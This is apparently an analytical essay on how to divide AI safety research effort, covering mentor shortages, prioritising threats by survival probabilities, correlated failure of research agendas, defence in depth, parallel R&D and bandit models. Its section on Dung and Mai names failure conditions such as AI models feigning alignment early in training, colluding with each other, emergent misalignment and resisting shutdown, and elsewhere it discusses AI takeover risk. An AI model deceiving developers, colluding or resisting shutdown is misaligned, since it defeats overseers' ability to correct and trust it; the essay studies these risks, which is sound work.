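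### The shortage of mentors in AI safety

Experienced researchers are probably the main limit on how many AI safety agendas can reach critical mass. The most direct evidence is *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, for which staff at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees reported that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations with money to spend therefore still turn away promising people and hire those who need hardly any supervision. Ryan Kidd of MATS similarly says that research training depends on scarce mentors, and that working independently is a worse option for many rejected applicants.

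Fellowships are growing much faster than the field's ability to employ the people they train. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and a cohort has room for about 120 fellows, with about 100 mentors. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Fellowship organisers expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships across all programmes this year, about twice as many as were counted in the whole field in 2025.

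A November 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, reported that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. So it may be easier to find someone who will supervise a newcomer for ten weeks than an organisation that can do it for years.

If a new agenda grew by 25 percent a year, it would take about six years to grow from five people to 20, and more than 13 years if it started with a lone founder. It could grow faster by taking people away from other agendas. In the meantime, the founder has few people to learn from. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* pointed out that founders must keep making hard judgements without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter expected most attempts to found new mechanistic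 interpretability organisations to fail, even though that agenda already exists.

In Cook and colleagues' data, a leader was worth about five other group members, so more leaders would be the best investment if they were available. But AI safety is short of experienced leaders and can't quickly hire more. Until it can, the field may get more from giving each leader as many juniors as they can supervise well than from asking half-trained researchers to start their own agendas.

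### Starting with very few people

A new agenda may not need critical mass at first. Two people can often find out whether an idea is promising long before anyone could turn it into a finished method. Twenty pairs working for six months use 20 researcher-years, the same as a team of 20 uses in a year. The field could test 20 ideas this way, then build a full team around the best. This works less well for ideas that show results only at a large scale, because a pair could wrongly reject them.

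Small teams may even have an advantage at this stage. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that smaller teams produced more disruptive work. Disruptive work is roughly work that later authors cite instead of what came before it. Other researchers used different controls and reported that larger teams were more disruptive. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) defends the original finding and attributes the conflicting result to the period over which those researchers counted citations.

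Established fields can also supply some of the missing people. A researcher who studies how to protect AI models from theft can use the tools, conferences and reviewers of computer security. One study in Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues' review found that a fairly stable network of outside collaborators was key to high productivity among biomedical researchers. Established fields are less help to someone working on a theory of safe AI that hardly anybody outside AI safety studies.

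AI may lower the number of people an agenda needs. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more routine experimental work. One experienced researcher with good AI tools might then do what used to take a team. But the interviewees said that senior engineers use these tools much better than juniors do, so the shortage of experienced people would remain.

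People who argue from critical mass often assume a threshold that nobody has measured. Aagaard and colleagues quote a 1994 complaint that governments around the world had concentrated research money on the basis of "little examined assumptions". In AI safety, uncertainty about the threshold weakens the case against small teams, as a change to the earlier example shows. With 40 people and a threshold known to be 20, putting 30 on A and 10 on B yields 42 percent less than putting everyone on A. If the threshold is equally likely to be 5, 20 or 80 for both agendas, the ten people on B have a one in three chance of being enough to achieve something. Putting everyone on A is still best, but the same split now yields only 8 percent less.

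## Dividing effort between threat models

The most likely threat isn't always the best one to work on, as the example of threats A and B showed. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, Toby Ord asks where extra time or money would "most reduce total risk", according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical notes on the book.

### From separate threats to total risk

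Suppose that several threats are independent, so that whether one strikes has no effect on the chances of the others. If threat i has probability rᵢ, humanity escapes it with probability 1 − rᵢ, and escapes all n threats with probability

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

This product is the chance of survival, where "survival" means avoiding every one of these catastrophes.

Suppose misaligned AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has a 10 percent chance. The chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. Halving the risk from misaligned AI raises it to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, while halving the risk from misuse raises it only to 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percent. If a team could halve either risk, it should choose the risk from misaligned AI.

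But suppose the effort that would halve the risk from misuse would cut the risk from misaligned AI only from 40 to 38 percent. Working on misaligned AI would then raise the chance of survival to 0.62 × 0.9 = 55.8 percent, while working on misuse would raise it to 57 percent. The team should therefore work on misuse, although that risk is only a quarter as large.

The team can get this answer more quickly by comparing how much its work would multiply the chance of escaping each threat: 62/60, or 1.033, for misaligned AI and 95/90, or 1.056, for misuse. Any other threats would scale both results equally, so the team can make the comparison without knowing what else might go wrong.

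Often nobody knows how much a given effort would reduce a threat. Ord proposes a Principle of Proportionality, under which the world should give each threat resources in proportion to its share of total risk when the threats are equally tractable or nobody can tell which is more tractable. Threats of 40 and 10 percent would get roughly an 80/20 split, the same as under logarithmic returns. But Ord thinks individuals and small groups will probably do best by working on a single risk.

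*A critique of The Precipice*, written by four people for a criticism contest, traces the principle to an article in which Cotton-Barratt states it as a conjecture. It mainly complains that Ord spends much of the book estimating probabilities and hardly any of it on tractability. The critics suspect that tractability differs a lot between threats. Biologists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI system would escape control. If they are right, misaligned AI should get a smaller share of the effort than its share of the total probability.

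### How reducing one threat changes the value of reducing another

Preventing one catastrophe only helps if no other catastrophe happens. If two independent threats each have a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival is 1 percent. Removing either threat raises it to 10 percent, a gain of 9 percentage points. Removing the other as well raises it to 100 percent, a gain of 90 points. In the milder example, halving the risk from misuse adds 3 points at first, but 4 points once someone else has halved the risk from misaligned AI.

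Ord treats this effect in an appendix to *The Precipice*. The philosopher Adam Elga, who studied it later, agrees with Ord that it makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. In a forum discussion, Elga compared a threat that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving with one where the chance is 99 percent. The same small increase in the chance of survival is worth 10 percent more on the first threat, and would be worth 24 percent more if the chance of surviving that threat were 80 percent. So someone who thinks every threat is unlikely can more or less add up the reductions in risk, but a pessimist has to multiply the chances of surviving each threat.

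Because the chance of surviving every threat is a product, pessimists with large budgets also have a reason to spread their effort, even if returns on each threat are linear. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving each of two threats, and a funder's whole budget would raise either chance to 80 percent. Spending everything on one threat gives a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent chance of surviving both, but an even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. If the chances start at 90 percent and the budget could raise one of them to 96 percent, splitting hardly matters, since the chance of surviving both is 86.5 percent with the split and 86.4 percent without it.

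Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide money among any number of independent threats with linear returns. The most should go to the threats with the lowest ratio of present survival chance to the improvement that money would bring. For instance, if the chances of surviving two threats are 4 and 40 percent, raising the first to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the overall chance of survival is then 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.8).

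Elga and colleagues then asked 2,072 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such threats. On average, participants spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when the researchers showed them how much the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each threat.

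The participants were laypeople, and Elga and colleagues accept that linear returns are unrealistic. Under diminishing returns, an even split sacrifices less risk reduction. Still, a funder's feeling that every threat deserves something may partly reflect this habit of splitting evenly. Elga and colleagues suggest comparing complete budgets, each shown with the total risk that would remain, instead of rating threats one at a time.

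### Threats with common causes

AI threats are probably not independent. A race between companies, for example, could make developers careless about misaligned AI and about misuse at the same time. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks, and recommends checking how far a conclusion changes under different assumptions, from fully correlated to fully anti-correlated. For threats of 40 and 10 percent, the check gives:

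| Relation between the threats | Total risk | Removing the 40% threat cuts it by | Removing the 10% threat cuts it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller strikes only where the larger would too | 40% | 30 points | nothing |
| Independent | 46% | 36 points | 6 points |
| The two never strike together | 50% | 40 points | 10 points |

Positive correlation between two threats strengthens the case for working on the larger one. If the smaller threat occurs only when the larger one does, preventing the smaller one saves nobody, because the larger one still happens.

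It also raises the value of working on a shared cause. Cutting both threats by a tenth, to 36 and 9 percent, raises survival from 54 to 58.2 percent, which is more than halving misuse achieves. Ord estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war contributes over a percentage point, more than most of the specific risks in his book. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects more broadly to treating risks as nearly independent and asking which is biggest.

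### What experts think is the likeliest route to catastrophe

The newest survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, asked about resources rather than probabilities. It was answered in February 2026 by 59 people who were due to attend a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk. Of these, 43 wanted more effort on preventing takeover by humans using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents on average favoured very slightly less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2).

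The question was about the current margin, so these answers don't mean that the respondents think a human takeover is more likely. One respondent explained that all the threats deserved far more support, so the answers reflected which threats were most neglected. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and that widely read memos for the event had argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

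*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews conducted with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Others stressed misuse, or slower processes such as extreme inequality, institutional collapse and a gradual loss of human influence. The interviewer warns that people who didn't mention a view didn't necessarily disagree with it. The sample included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with the takeover story.

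The older *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* comes closest to measuring which threat researchers consider most probable. It went to 135 researchers, 75 of whom replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100 percent among five scenarios, which included war and deliberate misuse, and a sixth option for anything else. The median answers for the five scenarios all lay between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. But individual researchers held firm, conflicting views about which scenarios were more likely.

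So a funder who trusts the group as a whole has no clear favourite among the scenarios, and even modest differences in tractability should decide where the money goes. A researcher who trusts only their own judgment usually has a favourite, and if all 75 researchers acted on their own views, they would spread out over the scenarios without anyone planning it.

All these samples consist of people who already take existential risk seriously. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team found "a very different story" from a fixation on existential threats.

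### Early and late arrival of advanced AI

Which work is useful also depends on when advanced AI arrives. In a talk on AI strategy, Cotton-Barratt (2017) distinguished four scenarios. If transformative AI is less than 10 years away, only people already well placed can do much, because there is no time for a degree and then a doctorate. If it is 10 to 25 years away, people can build careers, networks and academic fields. At 25 to 60 years, solid foundations matter more than speed. Beyond that, nobody can predict the problems, and the best preparation is to build institutions that help later generations deal with them.

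He argued for prioritizing scenarios by likelihood multiplied by leverage, meaning how much a year of someone's work would change the outcome if that scenario came true, rather than simply preparing for the most likely one. He also argued against doing only what seems useful in every scenario, since the best opportunities may be visible only to someone with a particular scenario in mind. Leverage falls as other people take the best opportunities, so the field needs a portfolio. People should discuss the likelihoods, the leverage and the rate of diminishing returns together, and then each look for gaps they are well suited to fill.

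Most projects in such a portfolio would still focus on one main scenario, but they shouldn't do damage in the others. For example, someone who publicly claims that AI will definitely arrive in five years may be ignored in year 15, when the warning is correct.

Cotton-Barratt thought people today should mostly leave the concrete problems of distant scenarios to those who will see them more clearly. He didn't say how much extra weight this gives to early scenarios. The logarithmic argument he and Ord had applied to fast takeoffs can be used for a rough estimate, because it implies that work is less valuable where others will do a lot of it.

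In the summit survey, respondents' median year for a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Among the 48 respondents who also gave a year for a 25 percent chance, the median was 2030. The scenario that Cotton-Barratt called imminent is now the median forecast, and a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 would finish only a year before 2033.

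Suppose AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving in 2030, 25 percent in 2033 and 50 percent in 2040. The headcounts given earlier imply that the field has done about 4,000 researcher-years of work since 2022. If it now has 1,400 people and grows by 25 percent a year, the totals are as follows.

| Arrival | Chance | Researcher-years by then | Value of one more (2040 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 9,300 | 5.4 |
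| 2033 | 25% | 19,800 | 2.5 |
| 2040 | 50% | 100,300 | 1 |

The last column divides each probability by the total work, as is correct for logarithmic returns. A researcher-year aimed at 2030 is worth more than five aimed at 2040, although 2040 is twice as likely. Some people should still do less urgent work. A year spent training a newcomer who adds ten researcher-years before 2040 does more good than a year of direct work aimed at 2030. A student who can't contribute until 2032 can't affect the earliest scenario.

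The result is sensitive to forecasts that are both wide and unstable. According to a commenter on the summit survey, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave ranges in January 2026 for the arrival of superintelligence of 2027 to 2195 and 2028 to 2165. Each range leaves a 10 percent chance on either side. By November, in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the group expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If a reader then moved half of the 2040 probability to 2030, work aimed at 2030 would be about 21 times as valuable as work aimed at 2040.

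Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also affect the choice between threats. Respondents to the summit survey who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. One possible reason is that a longer wait gives companies and other researchers time to solve the problem.

### The case for concentrating on one threat

If one threat is much larger than the rest, reducing it slightly can be worth more than eliminating a smaller one. In the discussion of the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent, and called it the main reason he expects massive human fatalities in that period. Cutting a 35 percent threat by a tenth multiplies the chance of survival by 1.054, slightly more than the 1.053 from eliminating an independent 5 percent threat. Someone with these estimates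 should assign most people to takeover risk unless the same effort would remove about ten times as large a fraction of the smaller threat. They could still support several research agendas for reducing takeover risk.

A second argument is that humanity must survive misaligned AI to benefit from work on anything else. That is true, but the same is true of every other threat in the product. For example, preventing an AI takeover does no good if an engineered pandemic kills everyone first.

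Misaligned AI does differ from the other threats if solving it would help to solve them. One reason *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives for working on AI risk is that safe and powerful AI systems could reduce existential risk. They might, for example, help detect new pathogens or design vaccines. In the example with threats of 40 and 10 percent, if the work that halves the risk from misaligned AI also halves the other threat, the chance of survival rises from 54 to 76 percent, instead of to 72.

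Work on one threat can also make another worse. Suppose the 10 percent threat is concentration of power, and safety researchers learn to make AI systems reliably obey whoever owns them. If this halves the danger from misaligned AI but doubles the danger from the systems' owners, the chance of survival rises only to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. If it raised the danger from owners to 32.5 percent, survival would be back at 54 percent, with no net gain from the work on misaligned AI.

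## Backing several research agendas against the same threat

Humanity has to escape every threat to survive, but one successful research agenda might be enough to deal with a given threat. So even a funder who cares only about misaligned AI can have a reason to back several agendas, because one may work where the others fail.

### The chance that at least one agenda works

If agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. Three agendas that are each 20 percent likely to succeed give a 48.8 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one works. The first contributes 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third 12.8, since a later agenda helps only if the earlier ones fail.

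Now suppose all three agendas assume that a model's harmful plans leave readable traces inside its network. This assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 40 percent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 20 percent chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or 39.2 percent. This is correlated failure, in which several agendas fail together because they depend on the same false assumption. If the three always succeeded or failed together, backing all of them would be no better than backing one.

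The funder could instead put all three teams on one agenda. Suppose tripling the agenda's staff raises its chance of success from 20 to 35 percent.

| What the three teams do | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Three independent agendas | 48.8% |
| Three agendas that share a 50% assumption | 39.2% |
| One agenda with triple the staff | 35% |
| Three agendas that stand or fall together | 20% |

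Spreading effort is better here unless the agendas are strongly correlated. If the assumption they share were only 40 percent likely to be true, and each agenda had a 50 percent chance of success if it was, spreading and concentrating would each have a 35 percent chance of success. Concentrating would beat even three independent agendas if tripling one agenda's staff raised its chance of success above 48.8 percent, which could happen if a single team is below critical mass.

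A shared assumption also limits the benefit of adding agendas. If the assumption is 50 percent likely to be true, the agendas that depend on it have at most a 50 percent chance of producing a success, however many there are. A fourth agenda of the same kind would add 4.3 percentage points to the 39.2 percent chance of success. An unrelated agenda with only a 10 percent chance of success would add 6.1 points. An agenda with a 10 percent chance overall that could work only if the assumption were false would add the full 10 points.

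### Choosing agendas by their assumptions

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should deliberately work under different assumptions, so that at least some of them turn out to be right. She described several ways in which the assumptions could differ:

- Future AI may or may not resemble today's systems. If it does, researchers can learn a lot by testing current systems. If it doesn't, they have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or look for other designs.
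- Researchers can work at different levels of abstraction. They could write explicit ethical rules for an AI system, or give it a general procedure for working out what people want. Krakovna suggested combining these, with a direct rule for something as stable as breathable air and a more abstract method for something as disputed as fairness.
- Researchers can define a concept directly or have the system learn it from data. One project tried to define an AI system's impact by breaking the world into about 20 billion variables, while another taught a system to do a backflip from human feedback.
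- A future system may be a single unified agent or a collection of separately trained parts, some of which could check the others.

Krakovna thought the field was neglecting modular systems and less common learning algorithms. She also wanted more abstract work on side effects and more experiments on how systems game their rewards. She considered an agenda worthwhile if it helps cover the reasonable assumptions. She defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work on these grounds, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

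This test is useful, but the funder still has to judge how promising each agenda is. An agenda with a unique assumption and a 1 percent chance of success adds at most one percentage point to the chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* recommends another way to guard against false assumptions, which is to pursue techniques that would be useful under either of two opposed pictures of the alignment problem. Suppose each picture has a 50 percent chance of being right. Two specialised agendas, one for each picture, give a 40 percent chance of success if each has a 40 percent chance under its own picture and none under the other. Two independent general agendas, each with a 20 percent chance under either picture, give a 36 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The general agendas do better than the specialised ones if each has more than about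 a 22.5 percent chance.

A long list of agendas may contain few separate bets. The same post says that most past alignment research went into a handful of approaches. Arb Research gave a single list of about ten assumptions for several varieties of iterative alignment, from changes during a model's first training to changes afterwards.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

AI developers already combine safeguards because each has flaws, a practice called defence in depth that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much its protection depends on whether the safeguards tend to fail together. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion. If they always failed together, the risk would be 10 percent, ten times the risk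 with a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the raters with an AI evaluator that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgments, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
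- Debate, the scalable oversight method mentioned earlier, relies on a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

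They asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. The first is a high "safety tax", meaning that the technique is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers may not use it. The second is that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. The third is that models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals, and the fourth is that AI systems collude with one another. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. The sixth is that judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it, and the seventh is that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

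Dung and Mai judged the 49 combinations by reasoning from the literature, without running experiments or estimating probabilities. For instance, they judged that RLHF could fail with very capable systems because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which ones are true. Debate could fail too, because people might be unable to judge a debate between such systems, just as gorillas couldn't judge one between humans. In the table, "yes" means that a technique can fail under that condition.

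| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
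| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add to current training methods, but they share five weaknesses. Adding RLAIF to RLHF does not protect against any of the conditions under which RLHF fails. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but a high safety tax, which Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects might be more willing to accept than competing companies. They also recommend studying how to combine debate with representation engineering, since poor generalisation is the only weakness they list for both. Poor generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, which makes it a priority for research too.

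By these judgments, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no confirmed weakness. But Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods, and nobody knows whether it would work together with representation engineering.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own. They also see value in keeping methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely.

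They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and it is inconsistent in places. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They treat extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. When they recommend representation engineering as a partner for debate, they say its only weakness is deception, but elsewhere they name poor generalisation as a key weakness. They also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which might fail under quite different conditions.

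A more basic limit is that two techniques with the same "yes" in the table may not fail together. For example, they might be vulnerable to different kinds of deception. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, and a shared weakness matters much less if the condition has a 1 percent chance of occurring than if it has a 50 percent chance.

Correlation between failures is easier to measure when researchers can run many tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as independent errors would have allowed. This result is a warning for techniques in which one AI system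 checks another, though the experiment didn't measure how often whole research agendas fail together.

### Parallel research on aircraft and bombs

Economists studied this problem in weapons development long before anyone applied it to AI safety. In 1961 Richard Nelson gave the example of designing a fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) sets out in full in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once, then complete only one, choosing a good design if it has found one.

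| Prototypes built at once | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |

A second prototype saves money and time, because it makes the air force less likely to end up with a bad design. A third saves more time but raises the cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

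Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this approach costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Building two or three at once is therefore better only if a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. An AI safety funder who expects dangerous systems within a few years has a similar reason to test agendas in parallel, since there may be no time for a second attempt.

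An earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), says that parallel work makes most sense when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI safety seems to meet the first two conditions, but it meets the third only for agendas that researchers can test on a small scale.

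The Manhattan Project shows how unreliable early rankings can be. The US authorities initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. In December 1941, separating uranium in centrifuges was among the favourites, but less than a year later the authorities cancelled the planned plant because the method had proved intractable. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from two other methods used together. Scherer warns, however, that an organisation running several projects may favour the same broad technical approach in all of them, which makes their results less independent.

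### Vaccine portfolios in the Covid-19 pandemic

In 2020 governments had to decide which vaccines to pay for before they knew which would work. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) modelled how many candidates a country should support. They assumed a 90 percent chance that no general problem would stop all vaccines. Established technologies, such as viral vectors, had an 80 percent chance of avoiding problems of their own, compared with 60 percent for RNA and 40 percent for DNA. Each subcategory of a technology had an 80 percent chance of avoiding its own problems. For an individual candidate, that chance ranged from 14 percent before human trials to 50 percent in the last phase of trials. A candidate succeeded only if nothing went wrong at any level.

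Multiplying these figures gives a late-stage viral-vector vaccine a 28.8 percent chance of success and a late-stage RNA vaccine 21.6 percent. Suppose a government already backs one viral-vector candidate. Adding another from the same subcategory raises the chance of at least one success to 43.2 percent. Adding an RNA candidate instead raises it to 43.5 percent, even though that candidate is less likely to succeed on its own.

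Under the model, the United States should have backed 27 vaccine candidates. This number isn't a guide to how many safety agendas to fund, because each additional successful vaccine would have let the country vaccinate people sooner, while a second solution to misaligned AI might add little. Spending half the ideal worldwide budget would still have produced $109 of the $137 in expected benefits per person.

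Ahuja and colleagues also tried a higher correlation within subcategories, and the recommended number of candidates rose to 30 for the United States and from 12 to 23 for Chile. They meant to hold each candidate's overall chance of success constant, but the change seems to have raised the chances of early-stage candidates considerably. The share of US capacity expected to succeed rose from 21 to 27 percent. The larger portfolios may therefore result as much from better odds as from higher correlation.

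The actual US programme, Operation Warp Speed, planned to support two vaccine candidates for each of four technologies and advanced six candidates in parallel, its chief operating officer told the Senate (Perna 2021, *On Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). Four of the six were eventually approved, according to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. In early 2021, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that the run of successes might have been luck, or that they might have underestimated the vaccines' chances of success or the correlation between them. We can't tell from one pandemic which explanation is right.

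The Center for Global Development, a think tank, used a model in which one vaccine's success or failure changes the odds for others based on similar technology. The same would apply to safety agendas that share an assumption. If the first of the three agendas in the earlier example fails, the probability that the assumption is true falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, and each remaining agenda's chance of success falls from 20 to 15 percent.

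### When one success is not enough

A funder has to ask what would make each project fail, because the names of agendas are a poor guide to whether they will fail together. Dung and Mai class RLAIF as learning from feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation as scalable oversight, but list exactly the same weaknesses for both in their table. Debate and iterated amplification are both scalable oversight, yet the only confirmed weakness they share is poor generalisation. Two projects called "interpretability" could both depend on dangerous behaviour having a stable representation inside the network, or they could depend on different things.

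Some techniques may also be useful only in combination. If safety needs one method to detect deception, another to remove it and a third to check the result, three independent agendas with a 20 percent chance each have only a 0.8 percent chance of all succeeding. If all three depend on the shared assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. If they either all succeed or all fail, it is 20 percent. Correlation helps here, so the funder should choose methods that work under the same assumptions.

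Even when one success is enough, somebody has to recognise it. Vaccine makers could do that by running trials with 30,000 to 50,000 participants. If an AI company had three safety methods that all looked good, but could use only one and couldn't tell which worked, picking at random would give it a 20 percent chance of choosing a working one, the same as if it had backed a single agenda.

Success may also be a matter of degree. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. A method that fails once in a million uses would still fail about a thousand times in a billion. Developers might then need to use several methods at once, which would help only if the methods don't all miss the same cases.

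Finally, companies might not adopt a method even if it works. Suppose three independent agendas would all produce expensive methods, and there is a 60 percent chance that companies would accept the expense. The chance that at least one agenda finds a working method is 48.8 percent, but the chance that companies also use it is only 29.3 percent. A single agenda with triple the staff would do better, at 31.5 percent, if its method were cheap enough to have a 90 percent chance of adoption. If a funder already backs the three expensive agendas, adding a fourth like them would raise the chance of success by 6.1 percentage points. Raising the chance of adoption to 80 percent, by persuading or requiring companies to accept the expense, would add 9.8 points.

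## Exploration by a single funder: bandit models and the value of information

The calculations so far assume that a funder estimates an agenda's chance of success only once. But funders learn as the work goes on and can then move people between agendas. Neel Nanda saw this learning as a reason for a diverse portfolio. It can justify work on an agenda that looks worse than the best one, provided the funder gets a usable answer in time to act on it.

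### The bandit problem

A bandit problem is a model of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, where the only way to learn about an option is to try it. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that pay out at different rates. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far (exploitation) may never discover that another machine, unlucky at first, is better, but continuing to try all the machines equally (exploration) wastes most of the money on bad ones.

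Suppose agenda A reliably yields 10 units of value a year. Agenda B is new and has a 20 percent chance of yielding 30 a year, but otherwise yields nothing. B's expected yield is 6 a year, so a funder who had to choose once and for all would choose A.

But suppose a year of work on B would show for certain whether it is any good. That year costs 4 in expectation, because the funder gets 6 on average instead of 10. In every later year, there is a 20 percent chance that the funder gets 30 instead of 10, which is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4. With a horizon of T years in total, the trial therefore changes the expected total by

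−4 + 4 × (T − 1).

Over two years, the trial yields the same total as A alone, and it yields more only if the horizon is longer. Over ten years, it adds 32 to the 100 that A alone would yield.

The gain of 4 a year is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. If A yielded 30 a year, the information would be worth nothing, because no result could make B the better choice.

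Now suppose a year on B gives a clear answer only one time in four, and the funder otherwise learns nothing. The expected gain falls to 1 for each later year, but the funder still gives up 4 during the trial, so the trial is worthwhile only if the horizon exceeds five years. Over ten years, a single trial is worth 5. Repeating it after each unclear result, while enough years remain to justify another trial, is worth about 10.8.

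Small trials are much easier to justify. If a tenth of the staff could learn as much about B in a year while everyone else stayed on A, the trial would lose only 0.4 and would be worthwhile over any horizon longer than about 1.1 years. But the team might fail because it is too small. If it failed to recognize a good agenda half the time, the gain would fall from 4 to 2 a year.

### Three rules for choosing

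Working out every possible sequence of trials is rarely practical when there are many options and the results are noisy. Mathematicians have found simpler rules, in which the funder gives each option a score and picks the one with the highest.

The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, measures what an option is worth when one counts what it might teach. It is the guaranteed yearly payoff, g, that would make a funder indifferent between taking the guarantee and trying the option first, with the right to switch to the guarantee later. Let β be the chance, each year, that the work will still matter the year after. The guarantee is worth g/(1 − β). Trying B yields 6 on average in the first year, then either 30 or g in each later year. Setting the two equal gives

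g = 6 / (1 − 0.8β).

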